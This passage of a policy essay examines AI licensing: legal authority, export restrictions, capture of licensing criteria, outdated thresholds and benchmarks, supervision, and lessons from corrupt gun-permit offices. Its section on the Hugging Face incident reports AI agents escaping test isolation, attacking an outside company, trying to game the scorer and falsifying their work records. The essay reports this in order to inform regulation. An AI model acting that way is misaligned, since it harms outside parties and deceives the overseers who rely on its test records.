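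An agency also needs legal authority to require a license. Under the major questions doctrine, it needs clear authorization from Congress before deciding matters of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from shifting electricity generation away from coal. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Mark and Scher concluded in September 2025 that no agency had the authority to license frontier models generally. They thought even the Defense Production Act, which presidents use to secure critical supplies, was a poor basis for restricting access to a model.

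Nine months later, the Commerce Department restricted two models through export law. Bloomberg published the department's letter to Anthropic on June 16, 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful. One regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from specified countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals generally. For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce would have to show that using Fable 5 counts as a "release" of the model's technology. Users get answers to their prompts without seeing the weights or code, and Commerce explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

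Commerce could reply that a foreign lab can copy many of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from a compiled program, which is also possible but laborious. The regulations don't treat giving a foreigner the compiled program as a release of the source code.

An ordinary agency would have to defend itself on these points under the APA. But section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's work under that law from the APA's rules on public comment, licensing procedure and judicial review. A company therefore can't ask a court to decide whether an export restriction was arbitrary and capricious. It can still claim that the restriction violates the Constitution or that Commerce exceeded its statutory powers. Claims that Commerce exceeded its powers rarely succeed,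 because the company must show much more than an ordinary legal error.

The government did little internal review of the letter either. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

Mark and Scher want Congress to give AI licensing a narrower exemption because writing rules takes so long. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule 90 more. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the drafting. Shall-issue licensing depends on written rules, so these delays give an agency a reason to decide case by case instead. Skipping public comment would speed up the rules and reduce outside scrutiny somewhat, but it would leave judicial review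 in place, which Larkspur needs far more than public comment.

### What a lawsuit can't fix

Courts are slow compared with AI companies. On June 23, Legion, a company that makes software for lawyers, sued over the Fable 5 directive. It had engineers in Canada and argued that it could never regain the ground it was losing, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Commerce lifted the controls a week later (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). That helped Legion but probably left a judge little to decide about whether such orders are legal. If Larkspur won its license after a year in court, it couldn't recover lost sales under the APA, which doesn't provide for damages.

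A judge can suspend a government decision while a case continues, but might refuse. When Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's supply chain risk label, an appeals court refused to suspend the label, but a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction against it, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

Judges also defer to agencies on technical questions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court accepted nuclear regulators' assumption that buried waste would release no radiation, and said that courts must be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. An AI agency could claim the same deference for almost any prediction about what a new model might do. This would help an official who uses an evaluator's note as an excuse as much as one who is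 honestly worried about it.

Finally, some companies won't sue officials whose approval they will need again. While Legion was suing, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter, Business Standard reported. Anthropic had already sued the Pentagon, so dependence doesn't always prevent a lawsuit. But Anthropic is large and well known, while a company like Larkspur might have one model and only enough money for a few more months. And when officials only ask a company to wait, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, it has no formal refusal to challenge.

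## How published criteria can shut out newcomers

A duty to approve every applicant that meets the criteria doesn't help Larkspur if only established labs can meet them. Whoever writes the criteria can keep out a whole class of companies before any of them applies, whereas an official with a grudge has to act against one company at a time.

### Why drafters copy the leading labs

Drafters can unintentionally favor established labs because it is hard to define what makes a general-purpose model safe. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues explain in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that testing a product before sale works best when the test imitates how people will use it, as car crash tests imitate common accidents. A general-purpose model has no particular task, and its developer may not know all of its uses at release. Regulators would also have to decide which capabilities are dangerous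 and find a way to measure them.

An agency that can't measure the outcome it wants can still require the practices of companies it considers careful. American states have done something similar with their disclosure laws. CSIS compared six state bills with international and industry frameworks, and found that the modest bills, which mirror existing industry practice, became law while the most demanding ones failed. Anthropic wrote one of those industry frameworks as a recommendation to legislators. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* advises developers to set up clear risk-assessment protocols, partly because this "helps shape evolving industry risk standards". If a lab writes its protocol now, an agency may include it in the licensing criteria two years later, and a company founded in the meantime would have to change its practices to comply.

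Published criteria can come to favor established labs without any bribery. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that a few firms with a lot at stake will put more effort into influencing rules than a scattered public will. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds that such influence often works through expertise and control of the agenda. For example, an agency with five engineers will ask the labs what a good security program looks like, and the labs will in good faith describe their own.

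Copying leading labs' practices into the criteria does harm when a different practice would be just as safe. Suppose each leading lab has a 40-person team that attacks its own models before release, and the agency makes such a team a criterion. Larkspur would fail it for hiring an outside firm instead, even though the firm finds the same flaws with 12 people. AEI makes the related point that companies that standardize their models to meet licensing requirements have fewer ways to compete.

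The record in the states doesn't show labs writing rules to exclude competitors. Opposition mostly made the bills less demanding, and the resulting laws don't regulate small developers. But labs would have more reason to try under a licensing system, because a license requirement can keep competitors off the market and a disclosure law can't.

### Evidence, old models and committee seats

Since a general-purpose model's uses are hard to predict, an agency might reasonably ask for records of real use, such as a year of incident reports from a million users. Only a company with a product already on the market has such records. Larkspur would need a license to collect the records required for a license. Guha and colleagues suggest trying out regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products before release and regulators learn from the results. A sandbox would give Larkspur some evidence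 to submit, though weaker than an established lab's. The criteria would therefore have to specify how much evidence is enough.

A credential requirement that looks neutral can also shut out newcomers if whoever controls the credential is biased. Guha and colleagues cite a historical account in which licensing doctors, cosmetologists and plumbers sharply reduced the number of Black Americans in those jobs, because unions and professional schools had racist admission policies. If an AI license requires an audit certificate and the few qualified auditors favor their large clients, Larkspur could be shut out in a similar way.

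A new licensing law also has to deal with models already on the market, and exempting them is easiest. Established labs could then keep selling while newcomers prepared their applications. Developers update their models often, and Guha and colleagues note that an update can change a model's behavior and risks, so regulators must decide when a developer has to reapply. If the law almost never requires this, a lab could turn an exempt model into something quite different over three years without filing anything, while Larkspur's first model would need a license from the start. Ending the exemption after a year would bring the old models under the same criteria.

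Technical committees would probably supply much of the detail. The European Union's AI Act relies on technical standards and codes of practice to turn its general requirements into specific duties. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Act gives industry a substantial role in shaping both and relies on them more heavily than earlier EU product laws did. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) calls AI a prime example of a field prone to capture, partly because a few companies hold most of the resources.

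In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that regulates stockbrokers. The leading labs would fund the body, which would write the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that once the body's tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea.

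Their support doesn't prove that the plan is self-serving, since the labs have their own reasons to fear a catastrophe. Hassabis also wants independent members to hold a majority on the board, with seats for government and open-source developers, though a startup that keeps its model closed would have no obvious representative on it. Even with an independent board, a body that depends on the leading labs for money and expertise could take most of its first drafts from them.

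FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the advocacy group Better Markets still found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in November that big tech companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

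### The same file on two budgets

Even criteria that nobody designed to favor large companies can burden small ones more. Suppose it costs $15 million a year to prepare a license application and keep it current, including an outside audit, security certification and capability tests. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The cost is the same for every company, because testing a model for bioweapons risk takes about the same number of expert hours no matter who built it. An established lab and Larkspur both have models safe enough to meet every criterion. The drafters then consider requiring a round-the-clock incident center, which would cost each company another $15 million a year.

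| | Established lab | Larkspur |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 billion | $150 million |
| Cost of the original file | 0.15% of budget | 10% of budget |
| Cost with the incident center | 0.3% of budget | 20% of budget |

If Larkspur expects a profit of $24 million a year before licensing costs, the original file leaves it with $9 million. The incident center turns that into a loss of $6 million, so Larkspur doesn't apply.

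The lab also pays $15 million more, but if Larkspur would have taken $40 million a year of the lab's profit, the lab comes out $25 million ahead. A company can therefore gain from a requirement that raises its own costs. The incident center might also prevent real harm, so the lab's willingness to pay for it isn't evidence of either good or bad faith. AEI quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's remark that utilities have often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition", but does not doubt that Sam Altman was sincere about safety when he asked Congress for licensing.

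Guha and colleagues expect AI licensing to favor incumbents for this reason, and warn that very onerous requirements could amount to a partial ban. They cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $985 million, but that figure covers all research and development, so it overstates the burden of approval. They also think licensing is particularly susceptible to capture, and cite research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher probability that a state licenses health care occupations. That research is better evidence of who wants licensing than of how the criteria get written. But they report studies in which licensing improved the quality of care in previously unregulated health occupations. Excluding some applicants may still be worthwhile if most of those excluded are dangerous.

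### A license as a "golden ticket"

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, objects to AI licensing as such. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he calls a license for the largest AI developers a "golden ticket", drawing on his experience of overseeing more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. He argues that every license excludes those without one, and that in broadcasting this produced near-monopolies whose economic power became political power. The government expected licensees to provide competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but the industry gradually got these expectations weakened or removed.

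The comparison with broadcasting is weaker for shall-issue licensing. Two radio stations can't use the same frequency in the same city, so the FCC has to turn away some qualified applicants. AI licenses have no such limit, so every company that qualifies could get one. Wheeler himself notes that AI models are not scarce the way airwaves are. His account of what happened after broadcasters got their licenses is more worrying, because AI companies could also lobby to loosen license holders' duties while leaving the entry criteria strict.

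Wheeler still wants a federal agency and standards, but the standards would apply to everyone and concern a product's effects rather than its design. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal and had to meet FCC limits like any other device. Such criteria would help Larkspur because they wouldn't depend on the size of its safety team. For example, an agency could hire experts to try to steal each applicant's model, and approve any security that withstood the attempt.

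But engineers can measure a toy's radio signal much more reliably than anyone can measure how far a model would help a terrorist, so for years some AI criteria will probably have to describe practices. Drafters could let an applicant show that a different practice is just as safe, but someone would then have to judge that claim, which would bring back some of the discretion that precise criteria were supposed to remove.

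### Exempting small companies

The simplest way to protect newcomers is to exempt them from licensing, as the Center for AI Policy's 2025 draft did with its spending threshold. A licensing law could borrow the thresholds in California's SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and a "large" frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Brookings estimates that about five to eight companies currently fall under the California law.

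The harder case is a newcomer that crosses a threshold. In the invented example, a company whose revenue had just passed $500 million would owe $15 million a year, or about 3% of its revenue, which most companies could afford. If the threshold concerned training instead, Larkspur might cross it before it had any customers, and would owe 10% of its budget just as it was becoming a serious competitor. An earlier text of the RAISE Act would have had this effect because it defined large developers by $100 million of spending on computing power, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis would exempt startups whose models are not frontier-class but cover any model that meets the benchmarks, so newcomers would lose the exemption once their models were good enough to compete with his company's.

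A revenue threshold is easier on newcomers, but revenue, like spending, is a poor guide to danger. Guha and colleagues make this criticism of a 2023 Senate bill that would have required licenses only from dominant platforms with many users and high sales. OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a company doesn't need market power to release a transformative model.

Legislators can avoid this choice by deciding separately who needs a license and who pays for the application. They could require a license for every sufficiently capable model and cover some of the cost for small companies. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes open-source compliance tools to lower fixed costs, and grants for academic and nonprofit developers. Paying the full cost for Larkspur and three similar companies would take $60 million a year on the invented figures. That seems cheap if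 it keeps four competitors in the market without weakening any safety tests.

### Contesting a rule that everyone can read

Another defense of published criteria is that people can object to them before they take effect, and objections do change the text. CSIS reports that the first version of the RAISE Act required outside evaluations of models, and that the drafters removed this requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, while Illinois kept one in its law.

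However, the companies best placed to object are those that already exist and can afford to follow a bill for a year. A startup founded after the comment period has no say, and it may be the company that the rule excludes. An agency could partly make up for this by estimating what each requirement would cost a company with Larkspur's budget.

Bias in a published rule is also easier to detect than bias in a refusal, since anyone can work out roughly what the rule costs a small company. Outsiders couldn't do this with the secret federal framework. In mid-October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covered as an unknown.

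Readers can see how burdensome a published rule is but not the motive behind it, and almost any burdensome requirement has a plausible safety reason. A biased rule also does more damage than a biased refusal, because it affects every newcomer for as long as it is in force. Many newcomers will never apply, so the share of applications approved is a poor measure of openness. An agency could approve every application it received even if its rules kept new companies out. The agency would learn more by counting applications from companies that have never held a license and by asking companies that gave up which requirement stopped them. If several name the same requirement, the agency should check whether a cheaper test would catch the same dangers.

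## How fixed criteria miss new AI risks

Published criteria can also fail by letting a dangerous model through. A licensing law usually sets a threshold for which developers must apply and pass marks for getting a license. Officials may examine a dangerous model and approve it because a pass mark is wrong, or never examine it because the threshold is wrong.

### Obeying a rule while its purpose fails

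Legislators want to license dangerous models, but nobody can measure danger directly, so they measure something that tends to accompany it. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Winter and Bullock call this substitute a proxy. They use the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a law relies on a proxy that doesn't work, so people can obey the law while its purpose fails. They borrow the idea from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming that this would teach it to finish quickly. The agent instead drove in circles, collecting the same bonuses repeatedly.

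Fixed legal definitions have sometimes covered too much and sometimes too little. In 2011, Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, but its definition also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. In 1992, Congress required royalties on digital music recorders but left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. A federal appeals court later ruled that an early MP3 player was exempt, and conceded that its decision would make the law largely ineffective.

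The usual threshold in AI bills, 10^26 computing operations, is a proxy for dangerous capabilities. In 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. If so, a threshold set between the two amounts would have required a license for only the weaker model. Computing power is still a useful proxy despite this one case, because it separates frontier models from small ones and a developer can calculate it before training. Winter and Bullock themselves think that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI almost certainly needed a threshold of this kind.

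A fixed threshold also gets worse with time. The computing power a given sum buys has doubled about every two years, according to the same article. If a training run at the threshold costs $80 million when the law passes, it will cost $10 million six years later. Developers also learn to do more with each operation. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple model to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5. A threshold that nobody updates will therefore require licenses for more and more ordinary models, including those of small companies. It will also exempt models as dangerous as the ones it was written to cover.

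The U.S. government had a similar problem with export controls on computers. In 1991, it restricted exports of any computer capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. By the end of 2000, it had raised the limit six times, to 85,000 million. By then, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so limiting single machines no longer served its purpose, but the government kept the measure until 2006.

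Officials can put an updated rule into effect within days, but companies can work around the old one until then. In October 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its chips to stay within the limits and legally kept selling them. Commerce announced a rule covering the modified chips a year later, which is a long time in AI, and the rule took effect in less than a week.

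### Tests that wear out

Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for AI models. When it released the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. About 14 months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch had since corrected the problem set and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise.

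No licensing bill uses FrontierMath, but the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft relied on other benchmarks and required a permit for any system that scored 80% on any of them. If FrontierMath's Tier 4 had been on the list, no model would have come close to that threshold in the summer of 2025, and soon every new frontier model would have exceeded it. The test would have helped officials distinguish between models for perhaps a year. By Mark and Scher's figures, issuing a new federal rule takes seven or eight months, not counting drafting, so an agency that noticed the problem halfway through that year would set a new threshold too late.

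Outdated tests cause different problems depending on how the law uses them. If the law denies a license to any model that scores above a limit on a hacking test, the rule becomes a ban on new models as scores rise, and the agency will be under pressure to raise the limit whether or not that is safe. If the law requires a minimum score on a safety test, developers will learn to train for the test, and high scores will become weaker evidence of safety each year.

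The tests may contain mistakes. In 2026, Epoch addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. An agency with discretion could disregard a test as soon as it learned of such errors. An agency bound by a strict shall-issue law would have to keep using the faulty test to approve or refuse models until someone changed the rule.

Some measurements of AI models become unreliable before the models reach a perfect score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. Suppose a law refused licenses to models with a time horizon above 40 hours. Nobody could reliably tell a model at 20 hours from one at 60. Officials would have to decide for themselves how to treat a result of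 "at least 16 hours", so they would have the most discretion over the most capable models.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. But according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They gained control of parts of its systems and obtained some private data.

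No human had told the agents to do this. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and they looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes attempts to look up solutions as a primary cause. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. Some agents recognized that attacking another company was outside their task but joined in anyway.

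KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

One of the outside investigators titled her essay about the case *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She studies AI misbehavior professionally, so it is hard to blame legislators for leaving the attack out of a list of criteria.

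A hacking score would have been a poor guide to this danger. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Under a law that capped hacking scores, those failures would have counted in the models' favor. But 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. The agents attacked outside systems partly because they couldn't solve the tasks they were given.

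The incident also bears on the warning in Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that training might encourage advanced models to behave well under testing but not in actual use. The ExploitGym agents recognized that they were taking a test, and some had read the published paper about it. They wrongly expected the scorer to check the records of their work for cheating, so they researched ways to falsify those records. METR found successful falsification, all small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. That figure doesn't measure how often models hide dangerous abilities from safety tests, but an official who reads a test record now has to consider whether the model altered it. Publishing a test's design makes the test fairer to applicants, but it can also help a model work out how to cheat.

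### Which criterion would have caught it?

A license to release models wouldn't have applied, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an unmarketed drug, by contrast, does little harm.

Discretionary review did no better. GPT-5.6 Sol agents played a smaller part in the attack, and the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release on July 8, the day the agents set up their main message board. However, OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards for the evaluation, so their behavior is weak evidence about the version the public received.

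California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the breach at Hugging Face fell outside its disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". But developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered reporting under the California, New York or Illinois laws.

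In Europe, the duty to report also depends on one disputed definition, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a software repository, and hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

Broader wording would have helped. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. The general point is plausible, though he has an obvious interest in making it. The FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, lists four kinds of critical incident, three of which require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. One of them, loss of control of a model, would probably have required OpenAI to report the July attack, but only once the company knew about it.

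Changing who is regulated would help too. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A regulator of companies could ask about a model that nobody planned to sell, though it would still have to know what to ask.

Legislators can now add a criterion for agents that communicate without permission. OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53 about a month after learning of the attack (Fortune, 2026). But Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the breach steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. Even a good fix is susceptible to what Carpenter and Ezell call the "Lucretius problem", a tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than what has already happened. A rule against unauthorized message boards would catch another message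 board but might miss a different kind of risk.

### Would a supervisor have noticed?

If a list can't name every danger, the law could let officials decide what to look into. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends supervision, an approach drawn from bank regulation. Supervisors can read a company's internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level. They then have discretion over how to respond, from giving informal advice to delaying a product or, in extreme cases, revoking a license. Wills thinks this suits frontier AI because the field changes too fast for rigid rules and supervisors can learn about models used only inside a company.

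Supervisors would have had time to act, because an OpenAI team noticed agents using an earlier message board and getting onto the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. On July 5, OpenAI opened a security incident and later rebuilt the affected system, but the leaders responsible didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, so the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. A supervisor who had read the May report could have asked why isolated agents were writing to each other and kept the tests from restarting until OpenAI had an answer.

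But OpenAI's own staff had the same report, and they probably understood the company's systems better than any supervisor would. A supervisor's main advantage would have been having no stake in finishing the tests on time, but that wouldn't guarantee that anyone would have picked this report out of all the others.

A legal right to information would also matter. METR's investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total at OpenAI's invitation, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. They acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgment calls in editing, although they stand by their conclusions. A supervisor whom the company can't turn away has less reason to worry about losing future access.

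METR wants outside investigators to establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior. It says a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The June executive order limits access to 30 days, so an official who found something strange on day 20 would probably have to decide without knowing the cause.

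Wills accepts that supervision has serious drawbacks. Supervisors may be arbitrary or biased, or may defer too much to companies that could offer them much higher salaries. Developers may not know how to comply, and hackers may target the information that supervisors collect. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he therefore argues that a government should use supervision only if no other form of regulation would work, the goal is important enough to outweigh the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The third is the most doubtful, because it depends on who the supervisors are and how many the government hires.

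His proposal also relies on proxies. Developers would have to submit to supervision before certain activities, such as training a model with computing power above a set threshold. If that threshold stops tracking risk, supervisors will have no right to visit the company they most need to see. This is less serious than an outdated pass mark, though, because a supervisor who is already inside a company can also examine its smaller models.

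### Judging a danger nobody can estimate

Gary Marcus wanted AI to go through the kind of approval the FDA uses for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell examine what makes that approval possible for drugs. The FDA can identify the exact molecule it is approving, observe the trials, and mostly knows what could go wrong. For example, researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, so officials know how to look for it and roughly how likely it is.

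People can describe some of the bad outcomes frontier AI might cause but can't assign them a probability, and there are others they haven't imagined at all. Carpenter and Ezell compare expert attempts to make a model misbehave with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices, because nobody designing them had imagined one.

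Officials with discretion are no better at imagining dangers than the people who write criteria, so discretion helps only if evidence of a danger appears, as the evaluator's note did in Larkspur's case.

Even when evaluators note something odd about a model, an official may find it hard to decide whether to refuse a license. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an agency receives 100 applications, and two of the models have a serious danger that no criterion covers. Evaluators note something odd about one of the dangerous models and about ten of the 98 harmless ones. An official who refuses a license over every such note would reject about ten harmless models along with the one dangerous model, and would still miss the other dangerous one.

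That might be worthwhile if the danger is an engineered pandemic. But a director who thinks it isn't worthwhile will follow up only some of the notes, which leaves room for favoritism. She could pursue the note about Larkspur and set aside the one about her friend's lab. More investigators would reduce the problem, because the agency could check all 11 models and refuse only the one that proved dangerous.

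An official could also justify almost any refusal by imagining a bad enough outcome. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the possibility of a horrific result shouldn't automatically lead to the strictest response, and that regulators should also consider how people would react to the danger. They conclude that the conditions for approval regulation of AI may not exist yet, and they recommend experimenting with policies and improving the tests first.

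### Staff, money and independence

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, has a budget of $15 million, according to Sexton's memo for Third Way. If an employee costs $250,000 a year, including overhead, the budget would pay for 60 people and leave nothing for computing.

Carpenter and Ezell report that government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. There are thousands of banks and only a handful of frontier developers, so the Federal Reserve's teams for the largest banks are a fairer comparison. In 2014, the Fed assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of 20 for six AI developers would need 120 people, not counting model testers, which is twice as many as CAISI could pay on these assumptions.

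Testing is expensive as well. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which OpenAI provided free. At full price, one such inquiry would take almost 3% of CAISI's annual budget. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The NSA also assesses models under the June order, but outsiders can't judge how much its classified work adds to the government's expertise.

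An agency this small would probably have to rely on what developers chose to show it. Carpenter and Ezell describe several ways a regulator could then go wrong. It might see a company's model but not all of its tests, or approve a model and never see a later modification. It might not know a developer exists. Following up after approval is hard even for well-established regulators. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study the drugs further. An AI agency that attached special conditions to its approval of doubtful models would face the same work with far fewer people.

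Funding would make officials' judgment useful only if the people who understand the models also had some say in the decision. By Sexton's account, the warning about Fable 5 went to officials who had not evaluated it, and CAISI reportedly had to pause its public reports that summer. If evaluators can't publish their findings and other officials can act without consulting them, discretion carries a risk of favoritism with little of the expertise that is supposed to justify it.

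## Evidence from gun permits, bank charters, building approvals and inspections

AI licensing is too new to show how rule-based or discretionary regimes work over many years, but gun permits, bank charters, building approvals and inspections have longer records. Most of those records concern large numbers of applicants and harms that could be repaired or compensated, whereas an AI agency would deal with a handful of developers and possibly with irreversible harms.

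### Gun permits for sale

The New York City police department's License Division issued handgun licenses. Applicants who wanted to carry a concealed gun for business had to convince its officers that they needed to, a kind of requirement that the Supreme Court struck down in 2022. In 2013, Alex Lichtenstein, a former leader of a Brooklyn neighborhood patrol, started working as an expediter, helping applicants through the process for a fee. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, he charged clients $10,000 to $16,000 per application and paid a sergeant in the division up to $1,000 for each. Nearly all the applications succeeded. In March 2017, a judge sentenced Lichtenstein to 32 months in prison.

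At those prices, the officers received at most a tenth of what the applicants paid, and some resented it. Paul Dean, the division's second-in-command, had approved many of the expediters' applications and accepted cash, catered meals and gun equipment from them. In 2015, he and another officer decided to retire, open their own expediting business and bribe their former colleagues. They also threatened to use their influence in the division to shut down a competing expediter unless he worked with them and paid them. Dean was sentenced to 18 months, the same office reported in *Former New York City Police Department Official Sentenced To 18 Months* (2019). An AI agency that refused to hire recent lab employees would still be open to this kind of scheme, in which officials plan to leave and profit from their contacts.

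Only part of this corruption depended on the division's discretion. Officers accepted false claims of business need, which nobody would pay them to do under a shall-issue law that required no special need. But they also skipped background checks, and licensed people with histories of domestic violence and at least one with a felony conviction. A shall-issue law can also disqualify such people, and an officer can still take a bribe to license them. In *Three Former Police Officers And Former Assistant District Attorney Arrested* (2017), prosecutors also alleged that a lawyer gave the sergeant gifts, including a watch worth about $8,000, and that some of his clients' renewals then took a day instead of the usual 30 to 40. Applicants have a reason to pay for faster processing under either kind of law.

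Still, a duty to approve would have removed much of the demand, because a law-abiding applicant has little reason to pay $10,000 for a license the police must issue anyway.

Local News Matters' *Santa Clara County Sheriff accused of corrupt misconduct in civil court filing* (2021) reports that a civil grand jury accused Sheriff Laurie Smith of Santa Clara County, California, of granting concealed-carry licenses based on whether people had donated to her campaign, belonged to the nonprofit Sheriff's Advisory Board or knew her personally. In November 2022, a jury found her guilty on six civil counts of corruption and willful misconduct. The only penalty was removal from office, and she had resigned three days before the verdict, according to Palo Alto Daily Post's *Jury convicts former Sheriff Laurie Smith of six civil counts*. One permit holder, a former head of the local NAACP, lost his permit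 after a falling-out with her, according to San José Spotlight's *The people at the center of Santa Clara County’s concealed gun scandal*.

This case is closer to AI licensing than the New York one. The head of an established lab is unlikely to bribe an official with cash, but donating to a campaign and joining an advisory board are legal, and each looks innocent on its own. The offices that would normally hold the official to account may also be too close to that official. The county's district attorney, its legal office and the state attorney general all declared conflicts of interest, so the San Francisco District Attorney's Office had to prosecute.

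Accusations that Smith's office gave gun permits to friends and donors went back to at least 2011, 11 years before the verdict, according to SFist's *Santa Clara County Sheriff Laurie Smith convicted on all counts* (2022). In its ruling on Chicago's park permits, the Supreme Court told judges to deal with favoritism when a pattern appears. A sheriff who favors some applicants will eventually leave a pattern if she decides on enough permits. If an agency licenses only six AI developers, the only evidence of favoritism may be one slow approval and one quick one.

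Neither case shows how common such corruption is. Both are known because investigators caught someone, and neither includes a comparison with a place where the police had to issue permits to everyone who qualified.

### How New York's legislature gave out bank charters

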